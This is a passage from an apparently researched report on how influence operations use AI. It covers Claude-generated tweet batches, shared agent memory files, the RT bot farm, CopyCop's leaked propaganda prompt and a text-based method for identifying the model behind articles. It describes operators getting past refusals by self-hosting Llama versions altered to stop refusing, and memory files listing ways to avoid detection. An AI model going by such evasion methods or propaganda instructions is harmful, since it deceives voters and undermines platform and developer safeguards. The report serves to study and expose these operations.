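The Kenyan operator, whom Anthropic found through a tip from OpenAI, worked on a much smaller scale. Under the marketing names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer", the operator had Claude turn promotions for retail brands into tweets that looked spontaneous, with a link in every fifth post. The operator used the same template, word for word, to produce tweets praising the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Other batches claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. In several sessions, Claude packaged 50 posts with a button to copy them all.

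Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message. The operator's tone suggests a link to the governing coalition, but Anthropic did not identify a client and found no evidence of government involvement.

The matching template is strong evidence that one method served both purposes, though it doesn't show which purpose came first. The larger cases also resemble marketing work. LKM's search-engine links are a standard marketing technique, and BBS's dashboards measured likes and views for each politician much as an advertiser would for each product. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory plausibly explains why marketing firms would adopt these tools early. They already produce short texts in bulk, schedule them and report the numbers to clients, so they need little reorganisation to add political work.

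### Shared files as a route of spread

The MEK operators' memory files are probably the most important detail in these reports for understanding how techniques spread. Each workspace on their platform, Viktor, had files to which users gradually added banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One user added the movement's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others.

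If a new volunteer opens a workspace and asks for ten Instagram captions, the agent reads the saved files along with the request, so the captions avoid the banned words and rely on approved sources. The volunteer doesn't need to know that those rules exist. In the systems Anthropic examined, a central setup like this meant that the people producing content never had to coordinate or know one another.

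Such files can hold some of the tacit knowledge that, in Horowitz's account, passes only between people who work together. A rule for managing accounts can specify how long a fake account should post about football before it mentions politics, and BBS wrote its warm-up period into software. Both the rule and the software can be copied in a second. A newcomer who receives such files starts with much of what previously took months of working alongside someone to learn, although the files can't hold everything an experienced operator knows, and a rule that worked last year may get accounts banned this year.

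Two users who never contact each other may still be following instructions from the same source, so separate accounts and infrastructure are weaker evidence of independence than they used to be. Investigators would do better to compare the instructions.

All the reuse that Anthropic documented took place within a single operation. No published case shows a doctrine or memory file moving from one organisation to another. The closest to an attempt is a course that one operator was building to teach the workflow. Anthropic did not connect the course to a named operation or report any students.

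### Large output, small audiences

Most of these operations reached few real people. The table leaves out the 2025 service, for which Anthropic gave a different kind of figure. It reported that the service's fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, which may only mean that they liked or answered that many people's posts. None of the service's content went viral, and the operator was aiming for long-term contact instead.

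| Operation | Output | Audience found by the developer | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2Z | About 150 accounts | At most 222 followers on X; usually 0–5 reactions on Facebook | Top of Two |
| LKM | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little observable engagement | Two |
| BBS | About 1,000 accounts and a news site | No breakout into real communities | Two |
| Bogus Bylines | Almost 100 articles, plus comments | Readers of about a dozen existing outlets; little response to comments | Four |
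| Bangladesh | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | None found beyond the channels carrying the videos | Three |
| MEK | Private chats, avatars, Instagram networks | Amount of real engagement unknown | Two |
| Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | None found | One |

LKM published about ninety times as many articles as Bogus Bylines but was rated two categories lower. The fake journalists in Bogus Bylines had access to existing audiences, including that of an outlet with nearly two million Facebook followers. Follower counts don't show how many people read the articles, which often drew few comments or reactions. Still, the comparison supports Nimmo's 2024 argument that AI does little to solve the problem of distribution. According to NPR, OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

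Bans account for some of the low figures. Anthropic stopped LKM before it could build an audience. OpenAI thought A2Z was close to Category Three when it lost access, since real people were already arguing with its accounts. A2Z relied so heavily on AI that a single ban disrupted almost every stage of its work. The record therefore doesn't show how these operations would have fared without interference.

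A small audience does not necessarily discourage new clients. BBS's dashboards showed millions of likes and views for one senior Malaysian official's account, but all of these figures came from the company's own tools. A client who relied on the dashboard could not easily tell voters from the company's fake accounts, and might renew the contract even if the campaign had persuaded no one.

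## Intelligence disclosures, court filings and operators' own documents

Government investigators might discover that the foundation is paying the communications firm that runs the fake farmers, which neither X nor a chatbot's developer would normally see. Investigators can get a court order for the firm's bank records, make an email provider identify a customer, seize computers and intercept calls. They can then uncover orders, payments, staff lists and purchases, which are the best evidence of how a technique passed from one operator to another.

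Governments also choose how much to publish and when. A court filing for a warrant needs only enough evidence to get it, and a sanctions notice may state conclusions with almost no evidence. Intelligence agencies hold back whatever might expose a source. The disclosing government is often the operation's target, so it has reasons to embarrass the sponsor.

### The bot farm that began at RT

On 9 July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian "bot farm", software that creates and runs fake accounts in bulk. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, the project began in early 2022, when a senior RT employee suggested it as a way to reach people outside the channel's broadcasts, and his superiors agreed.

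The Justice Department identifies this employee only as Individual A, who was then RT's deputy editor-in-chief. His developers started buying infrastructure in April 2022 and hid the fact that they were in Russia. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up what the affidavits call a private intelligence organisation, with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Its members included Individual A and other RT employees, who, like the officer, had access to the bot farm. That autumn the bot farm's accounts were posing as Americans on X. One supposed resident of Minneapolis posted a video of President Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces.

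Investigators traced the X accounts through the two domains. The software registered each account with an email address at one of them, 922 at the first and 46 at the second, VOA reported. Google supplied records that linked a registration to a name in Cyrillic, a Russian phone number and a Russian email account. The contact details used to buy the domains led to the software's lead developer, according to CyberScoop. X could have noticed the unusual email addresses, but it could not compel another company to hand over customer records.

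The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes how operators used the software through a control panel called Brigadir. One tab held fake identities, called "souls", and another held the actions they could carry out, called "thoughts". An operator picked a type of persona, and the program filled in any details left blank, such as location, political views and biography. The operator could then have one soul or a group of them like, share or comment on other people's posts.

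AI had a smaller part in this than the official label "AI-enhanced" suggests. Some accounts had complete profiles with generated photographs, and these did most of the posting. Others were nearly empty and mainly liked posts. A third group, which the FBI thought looked the most genuine, had no AI elements and used data collected by a web crawler. According to the advisory, many of the invented details came from Faker, a free tool that programmers normally use to fill test databases with made-up names and addresses.

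The RT bot farm is probably the clearest public example of an AI-assisted persona technique passing from one organisation to another, in this case from a state broadcaster to a group led by an intelligence officer. The technique spread through both the reuse of software and the movement of staff. The FSB didn't have to work out how to use the software because the people who had built it moved too. For the same reason, the case could count as one operator acquiring a new sponsor. According to the Justice Department's headline, RT developed the bot farm and the FSB operated it, while the FBI's advisory, issued the same day, describes the users as affiliates of RT. Neither document shows the software reaching another government or a private firm. The software worked only on X, although its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

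Neither document gives an audience figure for the posts. Not all 968 accounts were still active, because X had already suspended a significant number of them. RT neither confirmed nor denied the story and joked that working on the farm was a favourite pastime of millions of Russians.

A court in Arizona issued the warrants on 27 June 2024, and officials made the announcement twelve days later, about four months before the US presidential election. The posts they quoted were from the previous October and November. Officials may have wanted to warn voters, or the investigation may have taken that long.

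### Doppelgänger's meeting notes

Two months later an FBI agent asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to let the government seize 32 domains used by Doppelgänger, the operation that imitates real news sites. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) attributes the operation to three Russian organisations, the Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog. It places them under the direction and control of Russia's Presidential Administration, particularly Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff.

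The evidence includes the Social Design Agency's project proposals and its own notes from strategy meetings with Kiriyenko and other officials. No takedown report contains anything comparable. Meta can show that two networks shared a contractor, but these notes record meetings between the contractor and its sponsor.

The documents show that the contractors received instructions, though mainly about aims. They were to weaken support for Ukraine and influence voters in the United States and elsewhere. The agent mentions AI only once in summarizing the scheme, in a parenthesis saying that the operators made some of the advertisements with AI tools. The Kremlin may have told them to use such tools, or an employee may have signed up for one without being told to.

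Covert propaganda is not in itself a crime in the United States, so the agent had to show probable cause for money laundering and trademark offences. The affidavit therefore needed evidence about who bought the domains and whose brands they copied, but not about whether anyone read the articles. The agent also stated that the affidavit did not include everything the agent knew.

A contractor's notes are better evidence of what it was told to do than of what it achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) cites leaked documents in which Russian operators treat Western media attention as a measure of success. The Social Design Agency could therefore have used an article exposing its work to claim success in its next progress report.

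### Military intelligence money and Storm-1516

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin. The Treasury said that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had directed and funded the centre, and that its staff had used generative AI to produce false stories about candidates in the US election for a network of at least 100 imitation news sites. GRU money helped pay for a server to run the AI tools and for the rent on the apartment that housed it. With its own server, the centre did not have to rely on foreign hosting companies that might cut it off.

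The Treasury notice is the most direct published claim that a sponsor supplied a proxy with the means to use AI. The Doppelgänger affidavit ties contractors to the Kremlin, but the notice describes a sponsor paying for AI equipment. A detail such as the rent suggests a source with good access. But the Treasury did not publish the payment records, so outsiders cannot verify them. The notice also came eight weeks after the election it concerned.

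In May 2025, VIGINUM, France's agency for monitoring foreign digital interference, published a report on Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads staged or AI-altered videos, often of supposed whistleblowers. The operation hides the videos' origin by passing them through fake news sites and paid influencers. VIGINUM examined 77 of the operation's campaigns from August 2023 to March 2025 and connected it to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a suspected officer of the GRU's Unit 29155, and John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive living in Russia. Here too, the tactics spread through a sponsor that pays and directs proxies, and the operation publishes on Dougan's websites.

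The French and American accounts support each other, but they may rest partly on the same evidence because allied agencies share intelligence and read each other's reports. Despite both accounts, the EEAS still listed Storm-1516 in March 2026 as aligned with Russia but unattributed, even though the EU had already sanctioned Dougan.

Such differences can change whether a technique appears to have spread. Hanhijärvi credits the Social Design Agency with both Doppelgänger and Matryoshka, a video operation also known as Overload. The EEAS attributes Doppelgänger to the agency but leaves Overload unattributed. Both operations impersonate Western news organisations. If the agency runs both, it is reusing its own method, but if another firm runs Overload, one may have learned from the other.

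### What the EEAS counted in 2025

The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, but those incidents showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese channels. The sample therefore provides little evidence about Iran, the Emirates or anyone else, and the steep rise in AI use since 2024 could come from Russian and Chinese operators using it more often. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in her foreword that AI use has grown exponentially, but two annual figures can't establish that.

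X accounts for 88% of the posts, videos and other items recorded, partly because researchers could get data from it more easily than from most other large platforms.

The report describes several long-running operations in some detail:

| Operation | Activity in 2025 | Use of AI | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516 (Russia-aligned) | Five new networks with 453 websites | Cloned voices, videos, rewritten news | Typically 5,000 to 4 million views |
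| Overload (Russia-aligned) | More than 700 videos, up to 20 a day | Cloned voices, videos | Boosted almost entirely by its own known accounts |
| RRN and related outlets (Russia) | About 15 articles a week | Many of the articles | Almost all engagement was fake |
| Spamouflage (China-aligned) | Posts on X in separate clusters of accounts | Cartoons, videos impersonating dissidents | Low |
| Paperwall (China-aligned) | 108 more domains, 15 new languages | No clear evidence of language models | None given |

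In its report's chapter on AI, the EEAS groups Storm-1516 with Overload as a producer of obviously fake videos with little impact, but later in the report it describes Storm-1516 as the only one of these operations able to draw real engagement and enter genuine public debate. Both assessments could be true if viewers ignore the crude videos but share a few good ones, or if the operation succeeds mainly through the influencers it hires. It also uses methods that don't require AI: during 2025 it relied increasingly on such influencers, and it filmed staged footage of polling stations for the Moldovan election.

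The report's best evidence of purchase is a bot network on X that promoted both Overload and Spamouflage. Few accounts outside the two operations promoted either of them, so the same bots are unlikely to have found both by chance. The EEAS thinks the bots' owner received lists of posts to boost from different customers. This is close to evidence of a second client of the same supplier, which the Argon Labs case lacked. But the EEAS names no seller and has no contract, and the customers apparently bought amplification rather than an AI technique. Either customer could also have used the service without knowing about the other.

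Other changes in the data are easier to mistake for the spread of tactics between actors. After Moldova's election in September 2025, Storm-1516 and Overload turned most of their attention to Armenia, with similar stories about corrupt and immoral leaders. The same operators were using these methods on a new audience. Paperwall began filling its sites with translations from Russian outlets, which shows that one country's propaganda reused material from another's, but not that it also adopted any techniques.

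### Russian improvisation and Chinese systems

Hanhijärvi's paper for Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that advises European and NATO governments on hybrid threats, compares how China and Russia use AI in influence operations. She drew on published research and an expert workshop held in September 2025, the month her data collection ended.

In her account, Russia has large ambitions for AI but lacks the money, hardware and specialists to achieve them. Its operators mostly use whatever is on the open market, but they still work at a large scale. Chinese operators use foreign tools too, but they can also draw on strong domestic models, and they increasingly use AI to collect data and target individuals. This fits Horowitz's distinction between training a model and running one.

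Public records could exaggerate Russia's share of AI use, because a Russian operator who uses ChatGPT can turn up in one of OpenAI's reports, while a Chinese operator who runs a domestic model may never appear in any developer's report.

She concludes that AI has so far added to both countries' older methods without transforming them. Both still depend on cruder techniques, and most of their AI-assisted campaigns have reached few real people. The EEAS similarly describes operators in 2025 using AI to produce more material and accepting that much of it is poor.

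This was a reasonable reading of the evidence up to September 2025. Hanhijärvi expected that AI agents might later automate more stages of an operation, including running fake accounts. Part of that had already happened by April 2025, when Anthropic described the service in which Claude chose what each persona should do. The Iranian exiles' shared agent went further.

Both the EEAS and Hanhijärvi doubt that China and Russia cooperate closely, and they describe the two countries' promotion of each other's content as largely opportunistic. Hanhijärvi does mention that Beijing learned by observing how Russian messaging shaped foreign opinion after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that Chinese military thinkers were developing a concept called "algorithmic cognitive warfare". That would be imitation in doctrine, but it doesn't show whether any Chinese operator copied a particular AI technique.

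### How Russian groups talk about AI

Operators also discuss their work among themselves, sometimes in public. In June 2025, the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, published *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, a study of Telegram channels and other online forums used by state-linked and pro-Russian groups.

Some of the posts are job advertisements. One channel advertised for "neural network artists" who already worked with the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and who "can control generation rather than rely on luck". It also sought text-generation specialists. Pro-Russian hacker groups shared tutorials on generative AI and lists of tools for different purposes. Channels linked to Wagner explained how followers could use Whisk, a Google image tool.

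These posts are unusually direct evidence of people sharing methods beyond a single organisation. This route is hard to trace afterwards because anyone, including a marketing firm in another country, can read a public channel and copy a tutorial without leaving an invoice or travel record.

Wagner-linked channels also advertised courses in psychological operations and information warfare, which were supposed to help supporters recognise enemy manipulation and fake content. Somebody could use the same knowledge to make better fakes, but the study doesn't report that the courses taught this or that any graduate later ran an operation.

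The writers often criticized Russian technology. They complained that GigaChat and YandexGPT, the main domestic chatbots, avoided questions about whether Crimea was Russian, and some suspected the developers of disloyalty. Many still preferred Western models. Chinese military researchers have instead worried, according to Hanhijärvi, that the AI tools they used would have built-in Western biases.

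Wagner's supporters also mocked other Russians' AI pictures as shoddy work done "to report to the top for the sake of a tick". This criticism matches investigators' findings about quality, but it also promoted Wagner, which was presenting itself as the professional alternative, so it needs to be read with caution. The same applies to boasts. The hacker group NoName057(16), for example, cited outside research on AI misinformation as proof of its own effectiveness.

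The researchers chose Telegram channels partly by searching for AI-related terms, so they can't say how common such talk is among Russian operators generally. They also make no claim about the plans of senior intelligence officials, who are unlikely to discuss them on Telegram.

### What GoLaxy offered to sell

In August 2025, the researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson wrote in the *New York Times* about documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company with close ties to the country's security agencies and military. The newspaper's reporter Julian Barnes covered the documents the next day. According to Hanhijärvi's summary of the coverage, GoLaxy combined data mining with generative AI to follow particular people's views on social media, write messages tailored to each person, and adapt in real time as they replied. The documents linked this work to Taiwan and Hong Kong. GoLaxy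 denied running a bot network.

If the system works as described, it would do for thousands of people what the Iranian exiles' agent did for one activist's contacts. But the papers include a company's claims about its own product, and companies seeking government contracts have reason to exaggerate. The phrase "a highly efficient propaganda engine", which others have repeated, comes from an opinion essay in which Goldstein and Benson urged America to act.

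Graphika, which looks for influence operations across social media, has found no such campaign. A GoLaxy campaign could have gone unnoticed, because personas that hold convincing private conversations are much harder to spot than accounts that paste the same slogan, and an American firm could more easily miss an operation confined to Taiwan or Hong Kong. Still, a system that messages large numbers of people should eventually make mistakes that somebody notices, as other operators have done by publishing their prompts. The lack of a finding makes widespread use less likely but doesn't rule out a small trial.

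In this case, the technique would spread through state agencies buying it from a company. The papers are good evidence that GoLaxy wanted to sell such a system and had collected data to support it. To show that the technique had spread, investigators would need a contract, an agency's own records of using the system, or a persona in actual use that matched the documents.

### The closure of the American offices

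Several of the US bodies that investigated or publicised foreign influence operations no longer exist. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its authority. A smaller office took over some of its work until Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

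Rubio accused the State Department's office of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. In 2026, Sarah Rogers, the department's Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy, claimed that leaked documents proved the Global Engagement Center had been heavily involved in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that the Stanford Internet Observatory had started.

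DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replied that the centre had sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth forwarding to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them. She wrote that none of the tips included a request to censor anything. She is defending her own work, but others can check her count because Congress had released the documents three years earlier.

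The two sides disagree partly about what counts as censorship. DiResta considers a tip to be information if the company is free to ignore it. Critics argue that a company may feel unable to ignore a tip from a government that regulates it, even if the message includes no request. That objection applies even though there were few tips. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a major case about government pressure on social media companies lacked standing, so it didn't decide whether such contacts were unlawful.

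The closures have already left gaps in the public record. Hanhijärvi's section on Russia relies repeatedly on US government publications from 2024, including the bot farm announcement, the Meliorator advisory and a State Department statement on RT's covert activities. The Justice Department can still seek warrants, but fewer officials now have the job of finding cases and explaining them to the public. A drop in US disclosures after 2024 may therefore reflect the closures more than any change in foreign operations.

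European agencies can replace only part of this. The 2024 cases depended on American courts because the Russians had bought their domains through companies in the United States, and because Google and X are American. VIGINUM and the EEAS can study the websites and posts, but they can't simply order an American registrar to hand over its customer files. Technology companies now supply more of the public evidence about operations on their own services, but they may give outsiders very little to check it against, as X's announcement about 200,000 Chinese accounts showed.

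## Outside investigations of synthetic presenters and machine-written news

Outside investigators work mainly from what operators publish, including videos, web pages and the code behind them. They usually can't see an operator's chatbot sessions or bank statements. But they can follow an operation across many platforms, and other researchers can check their conclusions because most of the material is public.

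### From a typed script to a newsreader

Suppose the firm wants a television report in praise of the dam. It subscribes to an avatar service and picks a presenter from a catalogue. An employee pastes in a script, which a text-to-speech program reads aloud in the chosen language. Another program alters the presenter's mouth, frame by frame, to match the sounds. The employee adds a newsroom background, a logo and a strip of headlines. The British company Synthesia advertised avatars based on footage of real actors, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023). Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* notes that a video took minutes to make and that subscriptions started at $30 a month.

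In late 2022, Graphika was tracking Spamouflage when it noticed two videos from an outlet called Wolf News. One criticised the US government's response to gun violence, and the other called for cooperation between China and the United States. The analysts first thought the newsreaders were hired actors, because an unconnected operation in Pakistan had paid people to read its scripts. A reverse image search found the male newsreader in an advertisement for freight brokers, where he introduced himself as an avatar. Synthesia's catalogue listed him as "Jason" and the female newsreader as "Anna".

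Graphika had not seen a state-aligned operation use video of invented people before. Neither video got more than 300 views, and the scripts were full of grammatical mistakes. Synthesia banned political content and said it screened videos before releasing them, but its checks evidently missed these.

Graphika also reported that other operators had quickly adopted the same tactic, citing videos in which avatars claiming to be Americans supported Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Synthesia confirmed that its technology had produced the videos, according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*. But *Disinformation groups used AI to spread propaganda* dates the videos' discovery to January 2023, and Graphika did not publish its report until February. The videos' makers could not have learned the method from that report, and they probably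 hadn't seen two obscure Chinese videos either. Most likely they found Synthesia on their own, as its ordinary customers did.

### Islamic State's volunteer newsreaders

In March 2024, Islamic State gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow. Four days later, a 92-second bulletin about the attack appeared on a private platform affiliated with the group, according to The Washington Post's *These ISIS news anchors are AI fakes. Their propaganda is real* (2024). The bulletin's newsreader, who wore a helmet and fatigues, was AI-generated.

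*AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts* (Borgonovo, 2024) describes an Islamic State supporter who had released five news videos with an AI-generated presenter by 1 May. The supporter generated a character, used text-to-speech software to read official Islamic State statements in Arabic, and matched the character's lips to the audio. One bulletin about an operation in Nigeria used an image from Mozambique, and the supporter had cropped some old pictures to remove captions giving the real place and date.

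In May, a second group, Khurasan TV, began making Pashto newscasts about attacks by Islamic State's Afghan branch. Afghan Witness' *ISKP* (2024) matched several of Khurasan TV's presenters to Virbo, a commercial avatar program that anyone could download for free and whose terms of service did not explicitly forbid extremist content. Within about eighteen months of the Wolf News videos, supporters of China's party-state, a West African junta and a jihadist group had all used avatars from commercial catalogues or similar tools for political purposes.

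Khurasan TV may have copied the earlier bulletins. Those had appeared on Rocket.Chat, and supporters had been urging one another to move from there to TeleGuard, where Khurasan TV published, so the group's members would have had a good chance of seeing them. But reading the news is an obvious use for an avatar, and Afghan Witness thought the group was acting independently.

Some supporters objected to the AI newscasts on religious grounds, saying that Islam forbids images of living beings and that the voice software had learned from recordings of unbelievers. The first producer, known as Hisad, blurred the presenter's face, but critics said this was not enough and suggested using Hisad's own voice over an animated flag. Hisad kept posting AI newscasts. In Horowitz's terms, the technique had a low financial cost but required a change in doctrine, and a lone supporter could ignore the doctrine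 more easily than an official media office could.

Afghan Witness expected AI newscasts to be a passing trend among younger supporters. Borgonovo was less sure, because other users on the server described their own experiments with AI and nobody objected. Supporters have since found other uses for AI. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes an Islamic State supporter who used an open-source AI tool to spread propaganda translated into English.

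GNET also reports that in 2023 a media group that supports Islamic State published a guide to using AI tools without losing one's privacy, and that Islamic State's Afghan branch issued AI-powered courses for propagandists. These are among the few public cases of an armed movement deliberately teaching such skills. Nobody has shown that Hisad or Khurasan TV used the guide or the courses.

### A fake explosion at Evin Prison

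On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which is notorious for its treatment of political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05 an X account posted an AI-generated video that seemed to show the entrance blowing up, and several international news outlets republished it as real.

In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake X profiles. They named the network PRISONBREAK. Darren Linvill had spotted the first 37 accounts because they posted the same hashtags at the same hours, mostly through X's website instead of its phone app. The operators had created every account in 2023 but published 99.5% of their posts after January 2025. Partly hidden email addresses, which are more registration data than outsiders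 can usually see, suggested that about half the accounts had registered with the same obscure email provider.

About twenty minutes after the bombing ended, the accounts began posting that the area was safe and that Tehran's residents should go and free the prisoners. One post got 46,000 views, but the others got almost none, and the appeal failed.

Fittarelli and colleagues think that the operators knew about the raid in advance. This is plausible but not certain, because the video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and they concede that a prepared team with a video generator could conceivably have made it in that time. They also point to a second, professionally edited video that appeared within an hour of the raid, posting hours that fit a Middle Eastern working day, and messages that followed the course of Israel's campaign. They consider an Israeli agency or its contractor the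 most likely operator and an American agency the next most likely, but do not regard either attribution as conclusive. According to Dawn, a parallel investigation by Israeli newspapers found Israeli-funded campaigns in Persian that used fake personas and AI to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah.

TelAviv_Tehran, an account with an openly synthetic "reporter," posted its own AI video of the burning prison four minutes after the first clip. The researchers could examine 83 of the accounts that had reshared one of its posts. Seventy looked like paid engagement accounts, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. The two operations also posted several of the same videos. The researchers have medium confidence that they coordinated at least in part, though the overlap in accounts, on its own, could mean only that both bought promotion from the same seller.

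The prison video spread further than most AI propaganda. News outlets repeated it uncritically, which is Category Four on the Breakout Scale, and Israel's foreign minister reposted it, which would make it Category Five. But most of the network's output drew little attention. For example, a fake protest song with deepfakes of three Iranian singers had 466 views on YouTube two months after its release.

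### CopyCop's change of model

CopyCop, the network of imitation news sites that carries much of Storm-1516's material, has been active since 2023. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by the security company Recorded Future, counted more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. Each site seemed to upload one automatically every hour. The operators took stories from Fox News, Al Jazeera, French media and Russian newspapers, and used a language model to translate and slant them. Recorded Future identified some of the originals because the operators had left Russian headlines in the image file names.

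They also left a prompt in more than 90 articles on one site. The prompt was an instruction to take a conservative stance against the French government's "liberal policies" and side with the working class. Other traces suggested they had used OpenAI's models.

These articles seem to have had few readers, but they made each site look like a working newspaper. The operators could then add a story written by a person and have influencers promote it. On 1 April 2024, for example, the invented *London Crier* reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought King Charles's former house. One post sharing the story got over 250,000 views in a day. In May the operators registered 120 new sites in three days. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found over 1,000 author profiles but little or no sharing of the new AI-written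 articles.

The CopyCop network kept growing in 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes at least 200 new sites, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany's election. Some published in Swahili, Turkish and Ukrainian, which the network had not used before. The operators had used only six of 35 sites aimed at Americans to launch or promote their own stories. The rest carried rewritten news and were available for later use.

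By then the operators had probably stopped relying on American AI companies. John Mark Dougan, the American fugitive linked to the network, complained at a Moscow event in January 2025 that there were no good models for amplifying Russian news. He also mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. A television interview showed him using a script for Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer. One published article included model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023.

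Recorded Future's best candidates are two versions of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to stop them refusing requests. The evidence for a self-hosted model is strong, but the case for those two versions is weaker, because the knowledge cutoff dates that models output are often wrong and Recorded Future chose the two partly for their popularity.

Self-hosting protected CopyCop from account bans but apparently made its output somewhat worse. Removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. CopyCop's sites published the model's responses stating that it did not understand the request, which helped Recorded Future see how the system worked.

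### Falsos Amigos and the Chinese state broadcaster

A smaller network rewrote news to hide where it came from. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* describes 11 web domains, ten of them active, and 16 social media accounts. The sites published AI summaries and translations of articles from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. The operators left image prompts in the source code, including a request for a logo suited to children aged 8 to 16.

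The operators did a poor job of hiding that the articles came from CGTN. Every article had a reference box that linked to CGTN, and some pictures still had its logo. The articles also carried the same publication times as the originals, which suggests inside access, although software that imports articles can copy time stamps too. A security certificate was better evidence, because it named a company set up by CGTN and its parent broadcaster.

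Graphika said only that the operators were very likely in China. The French agency VIGINUM later tied the network to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, as Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* reports. ThreatCluster's *France Exposes Pro-Chinese Fake News Network Linked to CGTN* (2026) dates the finding to 4 June 2026. If VIGINUM is right, CGTN was disguising the source of its own articles, and no second operator had adopted the technique.

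The sites had little success. Facebook Pages with 3,000 to 6,000 followers usually got almost no reactions. One Page's early posts received up to 2,000 likes each, but in late April 2025 the number abruptly fell to one per post, which suggests that somebody had been paying for the likes.

Other Chinese networks of this kind do involve outside suppliers. Graphika's *Glass Onion* identified contracts between local government bodies and public relations firms and matched some of the work to articles on imitation news sites. Such contracts are rare evidence of a purchase, but the client may not know whether the firm uses AI.

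### The instructions inside the articles

In August 2026 a French team published a much closer study of CopyCop's writing. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites, dated between December 2024 and December 2025, with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France.

They first had a language model search every CopyCop article for traces of how it was produced. The model flagged 238 articles, or 9%, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 included comments on the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. Another 81 contained a claimed identity, usually that of an expert with over 30 years' experience, and most of these came from one site. The other 42 contained stray English.

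These figures are rough because the researchers did not check the model's performance against human readers. Some of the English may not come from a language model. One of the researchers' examples invites readers to subscribe to "get the latest posts sent to your email", which is stock wording on many WordPress sites, and CopyCop uses WordPress.

The most revealing leak is a checklist at the top of a single article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In it, the model reported how it had carried out ten instructions, which amount to the following:

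1. Extract the article from the source page.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Change the wording but keep the substance and the people.
4. Don't mention other media.
5. Condemn "Macron/Mercredi".
6. Condemn Zelensky and Ukraine's leadership.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leaders.
8. Dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentions them.
9. Speak well of Putin.
10. Don't write about people who are not in the original.

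The resulting article about Maxwell criticises Zelensky and praises Putin's "clear-sighted" vision. Rule 10 conflicts with several other rules whenever the source article is about something else. Rule 5 is even stranger because *mercredi* is French for Wednesday.

Icard and colleagues then looked for the effects of these rules across the whole collection. Quoted sentences made up 11% of the average CopyCop article and 32% of the average newspaper article, a difference that a ban on naming other media might produce. CopyCop's articles were also more negative, increasingly so towards the end. Nearly 10% of CopyCop's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper's.

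The match is suggestive, but human-written propaganda also tends to have fewer quotes and more complaints. The checklist proves that somebody used all ten rules once, and the notes about Macron in other articles suggest that at least one rule was used more widely.

### The rewriting test

The team also tried to identify the model from the text alone. They used an existing method based on the observation that a language model asked to improve a text usually changes it less if a language model wrote the original. To compare each article with each rewrite, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1.

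If a model polishes a 1,000-character CopyCop article and makes 300 changes without altering its length, the score is 0.7. If it makes 400 changes to a newspaper article of the same length, the score is 0.6. Consistently higher scores for CopyCop over thousands of articles would suggest that its text resembles the model's own writing.

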